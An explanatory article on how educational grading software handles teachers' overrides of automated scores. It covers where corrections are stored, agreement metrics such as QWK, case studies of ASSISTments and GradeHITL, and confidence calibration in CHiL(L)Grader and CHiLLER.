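# Teacher corrections of automated scores and how educational AI learns from them

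## How an automated score is corrected and where the correction goes

Automated grading software marks students' written work, from one-line science answers to essays and proofs. Many systems let a teacher review a mark and replace it. Some store the new mark and keep scoring as before, while others use it to change how they mark, give feedback to or teach later students.

Suppose the reference answer to a science question is "The motor will run" and a student writes "The motor will go on". The software marks this wrong, but the teacher marks it right because the two answers mean the same thing. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of grading by large language models (LLMs, the kind of software behind chatbots), points out that hand-written rules rarely cover every valid wording.

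An *automated score* is the mark the software gives a student's answer, including a simple right/wrong judgement. The teacher's replacement for that score is an *override*, and teachers can also override the software's written comments. Each override leaves a record called a *correction*, which contains the student's answer, the software's output and the teacher's replacement.

### How the software reaches its score

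The older methods compare texts. Early systems counted features such as answer length and shared words. These counts would not help much here, because "The motor will stop" shares as many words with the reference answer as "The motor will go on" does. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) tests a newer version, in which a model turns the student's answer and the reference answer into long lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning. The grade depends on how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Other systems compare the new answer with answers that people have already graded at each level.

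A trained model instead learns from thousands of marked answers. In *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,572 German school answers and trained models to match each answer to a level of the *rubric*, the written criteria for awarding marks. The model computes a match score *z* for every level, and the probability of level *j* is exp(*z_j*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all levels. If the motor answer's match scores were 0.2 for "incorrect", 1.5 for "partially correct" and 1.0 for "correct", the probabilities would be about 0.15, 0.53 and 0.32. The software would choose "partially correct", but without much confidence.

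An LLM can also grade without marked examples, using a prompt that contains the question, the rubric and the answer, but the wording of the prompt affects the scores. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six LLM configurations grade about 28 university exams, once with strict instructions and once with generous ones. The generous wording brought every configuration closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error per question fell from 2.48 points to 1.88 with no change to the model. *CHiLLER* (2026) reports that the same answer can also get different grades on repeated runs.

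Automated graders are known to have trouble with unusual wording. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, ran 17 small open models on two sets of science answers and estimated how hard each answer was to grade. The harder answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer, though the correlations were modest (−0.30 for one measure on one of the sets). On the hardest fifth of that set, even the most robust model they examined was right only 16.6% of the time. That figure is low partly because the models' own mistakes define which answers count as hard. Larger models would probably accept "go on", but they make other mistakes. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the software gave only partial credit to an entirely correct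 answer because it judged that the student had attached the right acidity values to the wrong hydrogen atoms.

### Scoring systems and tutoring systems

A scoring system gives a mark and perhaps a comment, while a tutoring system also decides what the student does next. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes two loops. The inner loop runs once per step of a problem and gives feedback and hints, and the outer loop runs once per problem and chooses the next one. A student model, the system's running estimate of what the student knows, links the two. According to *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026), the Cognitive Tutors, a long-established family of such systems, use a statistical model to update that estimate and keep choosing problems until the student has mastered every targeted skill.

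So the wrong mark on the motor answer does more harm in a tutoring system. The student loses the mark, may get a hint about something they already understand, and may then get another problem on the same idea.

### Five places a correction can go

The teacher's correction of the motor answer has five possible destinations, and a system may use several at once.

| Destination | Who it affects next | How to undo it |
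|---|---|---|
| This student's grade only | This student | Change the mark again |
| A store of examples | Students with similar answers, in every class that shares the store | Delete the entry and rescore the answers it influenced |
| The rubric or prompt | Everyone who answers this question under the new version | Restore the old version and rescore |
| The model's weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) | Every user of that model, possibly on unrelated questions | Go back to a saved copy and retrain without the correction |
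| The record of what the student knows | This student, through the next hint or problem | Recalculate from the log of answers, though the practice time is gone |

If the correction changes only one student's grade, the next student who writes "The motor will go on" gets the same wrong mark, and the teacher has to fix it again.

With a store, the software looks up relevant past cases and adds them to its prompt. The entry would probably help a student who writes "It goes on", but might not help one who writes "The shaft starts turning". *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design, GradeHITL, which stores experts' answers to questions that the software generates about the rubric. GradeHITL uses those answers to write extra grading rules, without changing the experts' original rubric or the model's weights.

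A rule applies to more answers than an example does. "Accept any wording that means the motor operates" covers the turning shaft too. It also covers any other answer the software interprets as matching, so a loosely written rule can lead the software to give marks to answers the teacher would reject.

Retraining the weights has the widest effect and is the hardest to inspect, because the motor correction isn't stored in any one place in the model. Retraining can also make the model worse at what it already does well. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), a system that retrains on teachers' corrections in cycles, agreement with human graders fell almost to chance when the researchers left older examples out of the retraining.

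When teachers correct a score, they can easily overlook the student model, which is the software's record of what a student knows. A teacher may fix the grade in one part of the software while the student model still counts the answer as wrong. The student then has full marks but still gets remedial problems.

Some of these arrangements create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose software learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. Retraining would not create this kind of loop if new cases entered the training data regardless of what the software decided.

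Suppose grading software sends a teacher only the answers it scores with low confidence. If it scores "The motor will go on" wrongly but with high confidence, the teacher never sees the answer to correct it, so retraining cannot fix the error. Errors can also go uncorrected when the teacher sees the automated score before she marks, because it can pull her own judgement towards it.

### Wrong overrides and errors that stay

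Reviewers make two kinds of mistakes, which leave different traces. A *mistaken override* replaces a right score with a wrong one, or one wrong score with another. An example would be if the software had accepted "The motor will go on" and a hurried teacher had marked it wrong. A *missed error* is a wrong automated score that a reviewer sees and leaves unchanged. Here the software wrongly rejects the answer, and the teacher glances at it and clicks "approve", perhaps out of a habit of trusting the machine.

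When a teacher mistakenly overrides a score, the correction stays in the log, where someone can find it later and question it. A scoring error the teacher misses is harder to trace because it leaves no record or, worse, an approval that looks the same as the approval of a correct score. A system that treats approvals as confirmed examples will then learn from its own mistake as if a teacher had confirmed it.

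Many wrong scores are never corrected because no reviewer looks at them. Whether an error is noticed depends partly on whether someone has a reason to complain. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) compared automated with human marking on 61 exams, and 54 kept the same grade. Three students got a worse grade than they had earned, and four got a better one. According to the study, the three can be expected to complain when they see their results, and the four to say nothing. A system that learns from corrections prompted by complaints would therefore learn mostly about where it grades too harshly.

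### Who decides what is right

All of these definitions depend on what counts as "right", which for open answers is a matter of judgement. Few teachers would reject "The motor will go on", but one drilling exact vocabulary might. VanLehn treats correctness as relative to the purpose of the instruction. His example is Sherlock, a tutor for troubleshooting aircraft electronics. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which steps were correct because the bases valued time and the cost of spare parts differently. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of human and AI tutors for programming, some students called their tutor "nitpicky" about wording, including one who was describing a human tutor.

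England's exam boards measure this disagreement on a large scale by mixing answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile and comparing the marks. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed about 16.4 million marking events from summer 2017. The chance that a candidate received the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would give, ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one combining English language and literature. The chance of receiving that grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 in every qualification, so most disagreements were within one grade. Rhead and colleagues also acknowledge that the definitive mark may be wrong, particularly where most examiners chose a different one.

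Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) says that an essay on the border between two descriptions might deserve 7 or 8, and neither mark is an error. The regulator's position is therefore that a board reviewing a mark must correct a wrong one but should not replace one legitimate mark with another. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviews after the summer 2025 exams found errors in 198,880 of 513,045 exam components, or 38.8%. The rate across all marking is presumably much lower, since this figure covers only components that went to review.

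Ofqual's distinction matters for software that learns from corrections. A teacher who changes a 7 to an equally defensible 8 has not fixed an error, but the change looks the same as the correction to the motor answer. A system that trains on the change learns that teacher's preference.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same mark. It has two faults. A near miss counts the same as a wild one, and a grader can score well by always guessing the commonest mark. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) addresses both. It builds on statistics that Cohen published in 1960 and 1968, as *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) recounts, and *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found it to be the most common measure in the studies it collected.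 The formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij}=\frac{r_i\,c_j}{N}$$

Here *O_ij* is the number of answers to which the teacher gave mark *i* and the software gave mark *j*. *E_ij* is the number expected by chance, which is the number of answers the teacher gave mark *i* (*r_i*) times the number the software gave mark *j* (*c_j*), divided by the total number of answers (*N*). Squaring the difference between the marks makes a two-mark gap count four times as much as a one-mark gap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

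Suppose the motor question carries two marks and 20 students answer it.

| | Software: 0 | Software: 1 | Software: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher: 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher: 2 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20 |

The teacher and the software agree on 2 + 1 + 13 = 16 answers, or 80%. The single answer in the bottom left cell is "The motor will go on", which the teacher gave two marks and the software gave none. It adds 4 to the top sum, and the three answers on which the scores differ by one mark add 1 each, for a total of 7. The bottom sum is 22.4, so QWK = 1 − 7/22.4 = 0.69.

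A program that gives everybody two marks would also agree with the teacher on 16 of the 20 answers. Its top and bottom sums are both 10, so its QWK is 0, which is fair because its marks don't depend on the answers.

Once the teacher overrides the score for the motor answer, agreement between her marks and the marks on record rises to 85% and QWK rises to 0.85. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives the usual QWK thresholds for working systems as above 0.70 for acceptable and above 0.80 for strong. Correcting one answer in this small class is enough to pass both thresholds, but the 0.85 measures the teacher and the software together, and the software's own QWK is still 0.69.

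QWK can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the marks are the same. If the teacher gives two marks to 19 answers and one mark to a 20th, and the software does the same but gives the lower mark to a different answer, they agree on 90% of answers but QWK is −0.05. For this reason, *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, reports a version of QWK without the correction for chance.

Human graders do not always meet the yardsticks either. Agreement among the expert annotators in *ALICE* ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, depending on the school subject and whether they were rating concepts or reasoning skills. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar averaged a weighted kappa of 0.47 on 15 answers, compared with 0.71 among three LLMs. Most of that gap came from three answers that the marking rules did not cover. The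 LLMs' closer agreement does not show that they were right, since they could share a mistake.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results on ten school questions and found no reliable link between where software scores wrongly and where human graders disagree, which gives little reason to treat the software's errors as differences of opinion. Human graders agreed best, at 0.968, on a question that asked children to name a character trait of a girl in a story. On that question the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495, often because the models accepted passing emotions such as "frustrated" as traits. These models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. Sapkota and Murshed used much newer models on their mathematics exams, and even the best matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of question scores. Their study had no second, independent set of human marks,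 however, so we can't tell from it how often two teachers would have matched each other.

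## Corrections stored as examples and rubric rules: ASSISTments and GradeHITL

Storing a teacher's correction as an example or adding it to the rubric can change later scores without retraining a model. ASSISTments, a free online mathematics platform for middle and high schools, has tried stored examples on a large scale. GradeHITL, the research system from the previous section, writes rubric rules.

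### How ASSISTments suggests a score

ASSISTments marks multiple-choice and numerical questions automatically. When a question asks students to explain their reasoning, the teacher scores each answer from 0 to 4. According to *Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (2025), the platform does not tie teachers to a rubric, so they can apply whatever standard they like. In 2020 researchers began piloting QUICK-Comments, which suggests one score and three comments for each of these explanations. The teacher can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions.

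The suggested score comes from a method that Baral, Botelho and colleagues described in *Improving Automated Scoring of Student Open Responses in Mathematics* (2021):

1. The software collects the answers to a problem that teachers have already scored.
2. A pre-trained language model called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores the lists.
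3. When a student submits a new answer to that problem, Sentence-BERT turns it into a list as well.
4. The software measures the distance between the new list and every stored one.
5. It suggests the score that a teacher gave the closest stored answer.

To suggest comments, the software ranks the stored answers in the same way and offers what teachers wrote on the three closest answers that have comments.

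The measure in step 4 is the Canberra distance. For two lists *x* and *y* it is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_i \frac{|x_i-y_i|}{|x_i|+|y_i|}$$

Dividing by the size of the numbers makes a gap of 0.1 count for more between small numbers than between large ones.

In an invented example, a problem reads "A $20 shirt is 25% off. Explain how to find the sale price." One stored answer is "I did 20 times 0.25", which got 1 point because it finds only the discount. Ana writes "I did 20 times 0.75", which is correct. The closest stored answer is the one about 0.25, so the software suggests 1 point. Ana's teacher changes the score to 4 and writes "Good, you went straight to the 75% that is left to pay."

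Ana's answer then joins the store. Later Ben writes "multiply 20 by .75". If Sentence-BERT produced two numbers per answer and not 768, the comparison might look like this, with Ben's answer at (0.3, 0.4):

| Stored answer | Teacher's score | Its numbers | Distance from Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did 20 times 0.25" | 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.1/0.5 + 0.2/1.0 = 0.40 |
| "I did 20 times 0.75" (Ana) | 4 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0/0.6 + 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |

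Ana's answer is closer to Ben's, so the software suggests 4 points for him and offers her teacher's comment. Ben may well attend a different school, because the software stores answers by problem rather than by teacher. One teacher's override can therefore change what another teacher sees.

The change does not happen at once. Developers used to rebuild the store by hand. Paley and Goto (2022) automated the job in a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *Creating Model Retraining and Logging Infrastructure to Grow QUICK-Comments*. Their program fetches each problem's answers with the scores and comments teachers gave them, encodes everything again and puts the new version into use. A full run took about a day on an ordinary graphics card and several days without one. They call this "retraining", but it updates only the collection of graded answers and leaves Sentence-BERT unchanged.

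When a problem has no graded answers yet, the software uses a formula that predicts the score from the number of words in the answer and their average length. This affected 65 of the 2,076 problems analysed in *Leveraging natural language processing to support automated assessment and feedback* (Botelho, Baral and colleagues, 2023). A suggestion based on these measures gives a teacher almost no information about whether the student is right. The researchers kept the formula because they thought teachers would find it confusing if only some answers came with a suggestion.

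### How good the suggestions were

The main dataset contained 150,477 answers from 27,199 students, scored by 970 teachers. Baral and colleagues removed blank answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as QWK does but weights all disagreements equally. Their baseline statistical model used only each student's ability and each problem's difficulty, and it reached a kappa of 0.370 without using the answer's text. Adding the nearest-answer suggestions, which do use the text, raised kappa only modestly, to 0.476, compared with 0.430 for the best method Erickson and colleagues had tested a year earlier.

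In practice, the software would have to work without that statistical model because the model would favour students with a record of high marks. In Botelho and colleagues' analysis, the nearest-answer scores alone had a kappa of 0.53 and a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1.26 points on the 0–4 scale.

The classroom results were much worse. Twelve paid middle school teachers used QUICK-Comments in the spring and autumn of 2020 and scored 30,371 answers with it. Kappa between the suggested scores and the teachers' final scores was about 0.1, even though the teachers could see the suggestions as they marked, which should if anything have raised agreement. Botelho and colleagues could not say why kappa was so far below the earlier result.

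Images may be part of the explanation. About 15% of the pilot answers included a picture, usually a photo of work on paper, and the software received only the image's web link. Baral and colleagues estimate that an image added more than two points to the average error. The problem a student was answering also mattered far more than who was marking, although the researchers had expected differences between teachers to matter more.

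Teachers used one of the suggested comments on 12.6% of answers. Botelho and colleagues call this promising because Google's SmartReply, the email feature that inspired QUICK-Comments, had a usage rate of 10% in its pilot. The comparison seems generous to QUICK-Comments, because a teacher has to read three comments against the student's work before rejecting them, while an email user can dismiss a suggested reply at a glance.

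The method also assumes that the closest answer deserves the same treatment. Botelho and colleagues tested this by asking 17 teachers to sort 5,539 answers to 67 problems into groups of similar answers, with no instructions on what "similar" meant. For each answer, the software then picked the three closest others, and the researchers counted how often teachers had put the pair in the same group. The best version, which used a model of sentence meaning, matched the teachers' grouping 62.3% of the time, so teachers had put more than a third of its pairs in different groups. It did about nine percentage points better than a crude method that only counts how many characters differ between two answers, which scored 53.6%.

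Numbers are a weak point for this mathematics tool. *Enhancing Auto-scoring of Student Open Responses* notes that Sentence-BERT may represent "the answer is 4.3333" and "the answer is 2.987" identically if it recognises neither number. In the shirt problem, a student who writes "I did 20 times 1.25" has raised the price instead of lowering it, but the software might well match this to Ana's answer and suggest full marks.

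The quality of the stored scores is another limit. One student in the dataset wrote only "I counted" and got 4 points. Teachers gave blank answers every score from 0 to 4, perhaps because some students handed in their work on paper. Botelho and colleagues also cite a study by Gurung and colleagues in which teachers regraded the same work one or two months later. Their agreement with their own earlier scores ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.74. A teacher at the bottom of that range would often override a suggestion that matched her earlier score.

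The software copies the single closest stored answer, so one bad entry can determine a suggestion. Using the three closest answers instead made almost no difference to accuracy (a kappa of 0.472 against 0.469 in the 2023 analysis), so a system could probably gain some protection against bad entries this way. Botelho and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum distance for a stored answer to count as a match.

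### What ASSISTments does now

By 2024 the same research group had a better method than nearest-answer scoring. *Automated Assessment in Math Education* (Baral, Worden and colleagues, 2024) used 50 problems with 100 scored answers each, putting 80 answers per problem in the store and keeping 20 for testing. The nearest-answer method had a kappa of 0.362. A small language model that the researchers had trained on the same 4,000 answers had a kappa of 0.422, and GPT-4, which received a rubric but no graded answers, had 0.266.

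GPT-4 matched the teacher's exact score less often than the nearest-answer method did, but its typical error was smaller (1.16 points against 1.36). That makes sense, because the score of a poorly matched answer can be off by any amount. The experienced teachers who reviewed the comments also preferred GPT-4's. All these models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform without examples.

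At that time ASSISTments was still using the nearest-answer method to suggest scores. Its own undated description, *Streamline Grading and Personalize Feedback with ASSISTments QUICK Comments*, says the system "continuously learns and improves" from teachers' input. Adding graded answers to the store would loosely fit that description. However, neither the 2021 nor the 2023 paper tested whether teachers' overrides improved later suggestions.

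A newer way of overriding scores seems to change only the student's own grade. *What's New in ASSISTments January 2026* announced that teachers can edit an automated score directly in the assignment report, for example to give partial credit on a problem with several steps. The edited score turns blue and carries over to the platform's reports and the school's grade book. ASSISTments describes no effect on how the software scores other students.

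The platform has meanwhile turned to generative AI, and in September 2025 it received a one-year, $500,000 federal grant to develop a tutor that scores written answers and responds to them immediately. According to the grant description, the Institute of Education Sciences' *Supporting Math Understanding in Title I Schools* (2025), more than 40% of the problems in a widely used mathematics curriculum call for written answers, but teachers on ASSISTments give feedback on them only 2% of the time. This is a serious obstacle to learning from corrections, because a store of teacher-graded answers grows only when teachers grade.

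ASSISTments' *From Lesson Planning to District Insights* describes a dashboard for districts, planned for the 2026–27 school year, that will summarise student work and recommend next steps. It also announces a connector that lets teachers write problems with Anthropic's Claude. Neither description mentions a role for teachers' corrections.

### Showing graded examples to a language model

Software that uses a language model can put several stored answers in the prompt instead of copying the score of the closest one. The model can then distinguish between answers such as 1.25 and 0.75.

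*Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, GradeRAG, for middle school science. Each stored example contains a student's answer, an expert's score and the expert's written reasons for it. In one example, a student argued that mixing coconut oil with lye causes a chemical reaction and listed properties that had changed. The expert gave partial credit and explained that the student had made a claim and cited evidence but had not connected the two. An override on ASSISTments records the new score and perhaps a comment to the student, whereas a GradeRAG example also gives the model the expert's reasons for the score. GradeRAG also searches curriculum documents and scoring guidelines and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

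Chu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini on 124 answers to three tasks, scoring three aspects of each answer separately. Adding the retrieved documents raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, but some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The highest accuracy, 95.7%, came with a kappa of zero, which a program would get by giving every answer the most common score.

Graded examples had mixed effects. Adding three to the prompt, without retrieved documents, raised accuracy in four of the nine comparisons and lowered it in five, although kappa rose in seven. Accuracy rose from 36% to 74% in one case and fell from 57% to 30% in another. Going from three examples to six helped in some cases and hurt in others. Each task had so few answers that a couple of students could noticeably change these figures, but the results don't show that adding more corrections to the prompt always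 helps.

Other systems vary what they retrieve. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) describes a grader that looks up three similar cases for each answer. If nobody has graded that question before, it searches cases from other questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), one version of the prompt combines examples with rules by labeling each example with the rubric items it meets. The model then decides whether the new answer meets each item, and the instructor's weights determine the score.

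CoGrader, a 2025 research system for grading student project reports, has instructors supply benchmark reports. Choosing them deliberately should keep out stray examples like the "I counted" answer, but it adds work before grading starts, and a handful of reports cannot cover everything students will write.

### How GradeHITL turns answers into rules

GradeHITL works on the rubric. Li and colleagues argue that rubrics often contain specialist terms that a language model cannot work out from scored examples alone, so they have the model generate questions about those terms.

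GPT-4o first uses the current rubric to grade answers that experts have already scored, and explains its reasoning. The software collects the cases where GPT-4o's scores differ from the experts'. A second prompt gives the model the rubric and some scored answers and instructs it to write questions about anything unclear. These might be about what a term in the rubric means, what a detail in a student's answer refers to, or how fully an answer has to express an idea to earn the mark.

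This produces far more questions than anyone would want to answer, so GradeHITL ranks them by the model's confidence in the grade that prompted each one and sends the lowest-ranked to a human expert. In the experiments, one expert answered the questions where confidence was lowest, and another language model answered the rest. The software then adds each question and its answer to the grading prompt, tests them on a set of scored responses, and keeps only the pairs that lead to correct grades.

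In the shirt problem, suppose the rubric requires "a complete method". The model might generate a question for the expert about whether multiplying by 0.75 counts, or whether the student must calculate the discount first. The expert replies that going straight to 0.75 is fine.

The rewriting happens in small batches. Half of each batch consists of answers similar to ones the model found especially hard, and the other half is random. To find the hard ones, GradeHITL compares the probability the model gives the right score *y* with the probability it gives the most likely wrong score *s*:

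$$\psi=\frac{\max_{s\neq y}\log P(s)}{\log P(y)}$$

If the model gives a wrong score a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.1, ψ is −0.22/−2.30, or about 0.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, ψ is about 10. A low ψ therefore means the model is confidently wrong. A grader that refers only its low-confidence scores to a teacher would miss these answers, but GradeHITL can find them because it already has the experts' scores for the training answers.

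For each batch, a small trained model selects two question-and-answer pairs from a pool of 30. In training, it received a reward of +1 when a selected pair led to a rubric that fixed a wrong grade and −1 when it did not. GPT-4o uses the selected pairs to identify the causes of the grading errors and suggest changes. It then writes or edits "adaptation rules" at the end of the rubric, such as "Accept a single multiplication by the share of the price still to pay." GradeHITL develops several versions of the rubric in parallel and keeps those that grade best.

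### What the human answers added

Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL using 1,376 answers that teachers in a national research study gave to six questions about teaching mathematics. Two experts scored each answer on a three-point scale, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers used 80% of the answers to revise the rubrics and the rest to test them.

The fairest comparison is with GradeOpt, an earlier system from largely the same group that revises rubrics in a similar way but asks nobody anything. These are averages across the six questions, calculated from the published results:

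| How GPT-4o graded | Accuracy | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised rubric | 62.2% | 0.555 |
| Automatic revision (GradeOpt) | 79.5% | 0.740 |
| GradeHITL, with question-and-answer pairs picked at random | 79.5% | 0.717 |
| GradeHITL, with pairs picked by the trained selector | 82.0% | 0.765 |

Most of the improvement came from automatic revision, which added about 17 percentage points to accuracy. Asking questions added another 2.5 points, or about seven more correct grades, since the test sets contained roughly 275 answers. On one question GradeHITL's QWK was 0.75, below GradeOpt's 0.77, and on another the two tied at 0.54, although Li and colleagues say GradeHITL consistently performed best.

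The advantage disappeared when the pairs were picked at random. An expert's answer apparently helped only when the software applied it to the right errors. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the human, because a language model supplied many of the answers and Li and colleagues did not test the two sources separately. That experiment would be inexpensive, and with today's models the language model's answers might do nearly as well as the expert's.

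A physics study from December 2024 supports the larger finding that rewriting the rubric matters a great deal. In that study, refining the explanations attached to the rubric brought the largest gain in grading accuracy.

GradeHITL also needs many scored answers before it can start. Its rubric revisions drew on about 180 expert-scored answers per question, while the typical problem in the main ASSISTments dataset had 47, pooled from every teacher who had used the problem. A teacher with one class of 30 could not run GradeHITL as Li and colleagues tested it, but she could write a rule herself after noticing the same scoring error a few times.

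### Choosing between an example and a rule

Ana's teacher could either store Ana's answer or add the rule about the share of the price still to pay. Either should help Ben, who wrote almost the same thing. As with the motor question, the rule would also cover correct answers worded quite differently, which the stored example might miss. With the stored example, the student who multiplied by 1.25 could get full marks because the answer resembles Ana's, but a model that applies the rule properly would reject it.

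The rule does worse with Dev, who writes "I multiplied by 0.75 because the discount is 75%." He multiplied by the right number for the wrong reason, but he still gets the marks under the rule as written. A teacher in another school might also want her class to show the discount as a separate step, and if both classes share the rubric, the new rule overrides her preference.

A stored example usually affects fewer students than a rule does, but it is harder to predict which ones. Reading Ana's answer isn't enough to tell, because its effect depends on what else is in the store. If another teacher adds a closer match to Ben's answer, Ana's answer no longer affects his score. With a rule, anyone can read it and object before it does any harm.

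GradeHITL also tests each question-and-answer pair on scored answers before using it, and it keeps a revised rubric only if it grades well overall. In the ASSISTments process that Paley and Goto describe, a teacher's score enters the store at the next rebuild without any test of whether it improves the suggestions. A score that the teacher simply accepted from the software would presumably enter the same way as one she had thought about.

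After deleting a bad example, someone still has to find the students it affected. Paley and Goto's system would help because it keeps its old models and logs its suggestions, but Paley and Goto do not describe recording which stored answer each suggestion came from.

The effects of deleting a rule are hard to trace. The language model uses the whole rubric each time it grades, and Li and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can change its output considerably. Deleting the rule about 0.75 could therefore change the scores of students who never multiplied by 0.75, and the only way to find out is to grade everyone again.

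## Corrections used to retrain the scorer: CHiL(L)Grader and CHiLLER

Some systems use teachers' corrections to retrain the model itself, rather than only storing them as examples or rubric rules. A group at Stockholm University has published the fullest account of how to do this. In March 2026 the group described *CHiL(L)Grader*, which refers uncertain grades to a teacher and retrains on the teacher's grades. In November it described *CHiLLER*, which adds a teacher interface and comments that cite the lecture material.

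The researchers give the example of an answer worth up to 5 points. The model gives it 3 points with 40% confidence, which is low enough for the software to refer it to a teacher, who changes the grade to 4. After retraining, the model gives a similar answer 4 points with 80% confidence, so the teacher doesn't have to review it. This works only if the model is less confident when its grades are wrong and retraining improves its later grades. The evidence that low confidence identifies wrong grades is fairly good, at least for large errors, but the evidence that retraining helps is much weaker than the headline results suggest.

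### How the software calculates its confidence

Both systems use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers first *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, specific set of graded student answers.

The software doesn't simply let the model write a grade. It takes every possible grade in turn and works out how likely the model would be to write it, which gives a log-likelihood *z* for each one. It then turns these into probabilities with the formula from the first section, except that it first divides each *z* by a number *T*:

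$$P(g;T)=\frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

The grade *g* with the highest probability becomes the automated score, and that probability is the software's confidence. *T* is called the temperature, and adjusting it is known as temperature scaling. Suppose a question carries two marks and the log-likelihoods for 0, 1 and 2 marks are −5, −2 and −1:

| Temperature | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
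| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The answer gets two marks at every temperature, and only the confidence changes. If the software accepts grades with a confidence of at least 0.6, it accepts this one at a temperature of 1 and refers it to the teacher at a temperature of 2.

The right temperature is the one that makes the confidence honest. Among all the grades with a confidence of about 0.8, about 80% should be right. This match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is *calibration*, and the usual measure of how far a system misses it is the expected calibration error (ECE):

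$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

To calculate the ECE, the researchers sort the *n* answers into ten bands *b* by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band, *n_b*. Say 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% of their grades are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. *CHiL(L)Grader* treats anything below 0.1 as acceptable. Its software tries temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 on answers that people have already graded and keeps the one with the lowest ECE.

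The group tested this on three datasets. DAMI contains answers from a master's course in data mining, SciEntsBank has science answers from children in grades 3 to 6, and EngSAF has answers from 25 engineering courses. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.270 to 0.094 on DAMI and from 0.097 to 0.046 on EngSAF. On SciEntsBank the ECE barely changed, from 0.089 to 0.084.

The largest improvement came from correcting underconfidence, although the paper presents overconfidence as the problem to solve. The best temperature for DAMI was 0.337, which raises confidence, so the model's confidence had been lower than its accuracy. The best temperature also doesn't carry over well from year to year. With a temperature from earlier editions of the same course, *CHiLLER* was overconfident on the spring 2025 exam, and the researchers had to reset the temperature using newly graded answers.

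Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores separate right grades from wrong ones. A grader that is right 75% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.75 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a teacher find the wrong grades. Temperature scaling can't do much about this. With only two possible grades, it never changes how the answers rank by confidence, and with more grades it can change the ranking only somewhat.

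### Moving the threshold

The software sends a score to a human when its confidence in that score is below the *confidence threshold*. *Coverage* is the share of answers whose automated score the software accepts without review. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the accepted scores more accurate.

*CHiLLER* reports this trade-off on 180 answers from the 2025 exam that the researchers had kept out of training. The model's grade differed from the teacher's on 46 of them, and on 12 the gap was two marks or more, which the researchers call a large error. They had fixed the threshold at 0.50 before the test. The counts of all wrong grades in this table follow from the published percentages:

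| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors caught (of 12) | All wrong grades caught (of 46) | Accepted grades that match the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 12 | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 19 | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 29 | 86.6% |

At 0.50, the teacher reviews 29 answers, or 16%, and sees 9 of the 12 large errors. A random selection of 29 answers would include about two, so the confidence score clearly helps find large errors. With only 12 errors to judge from, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

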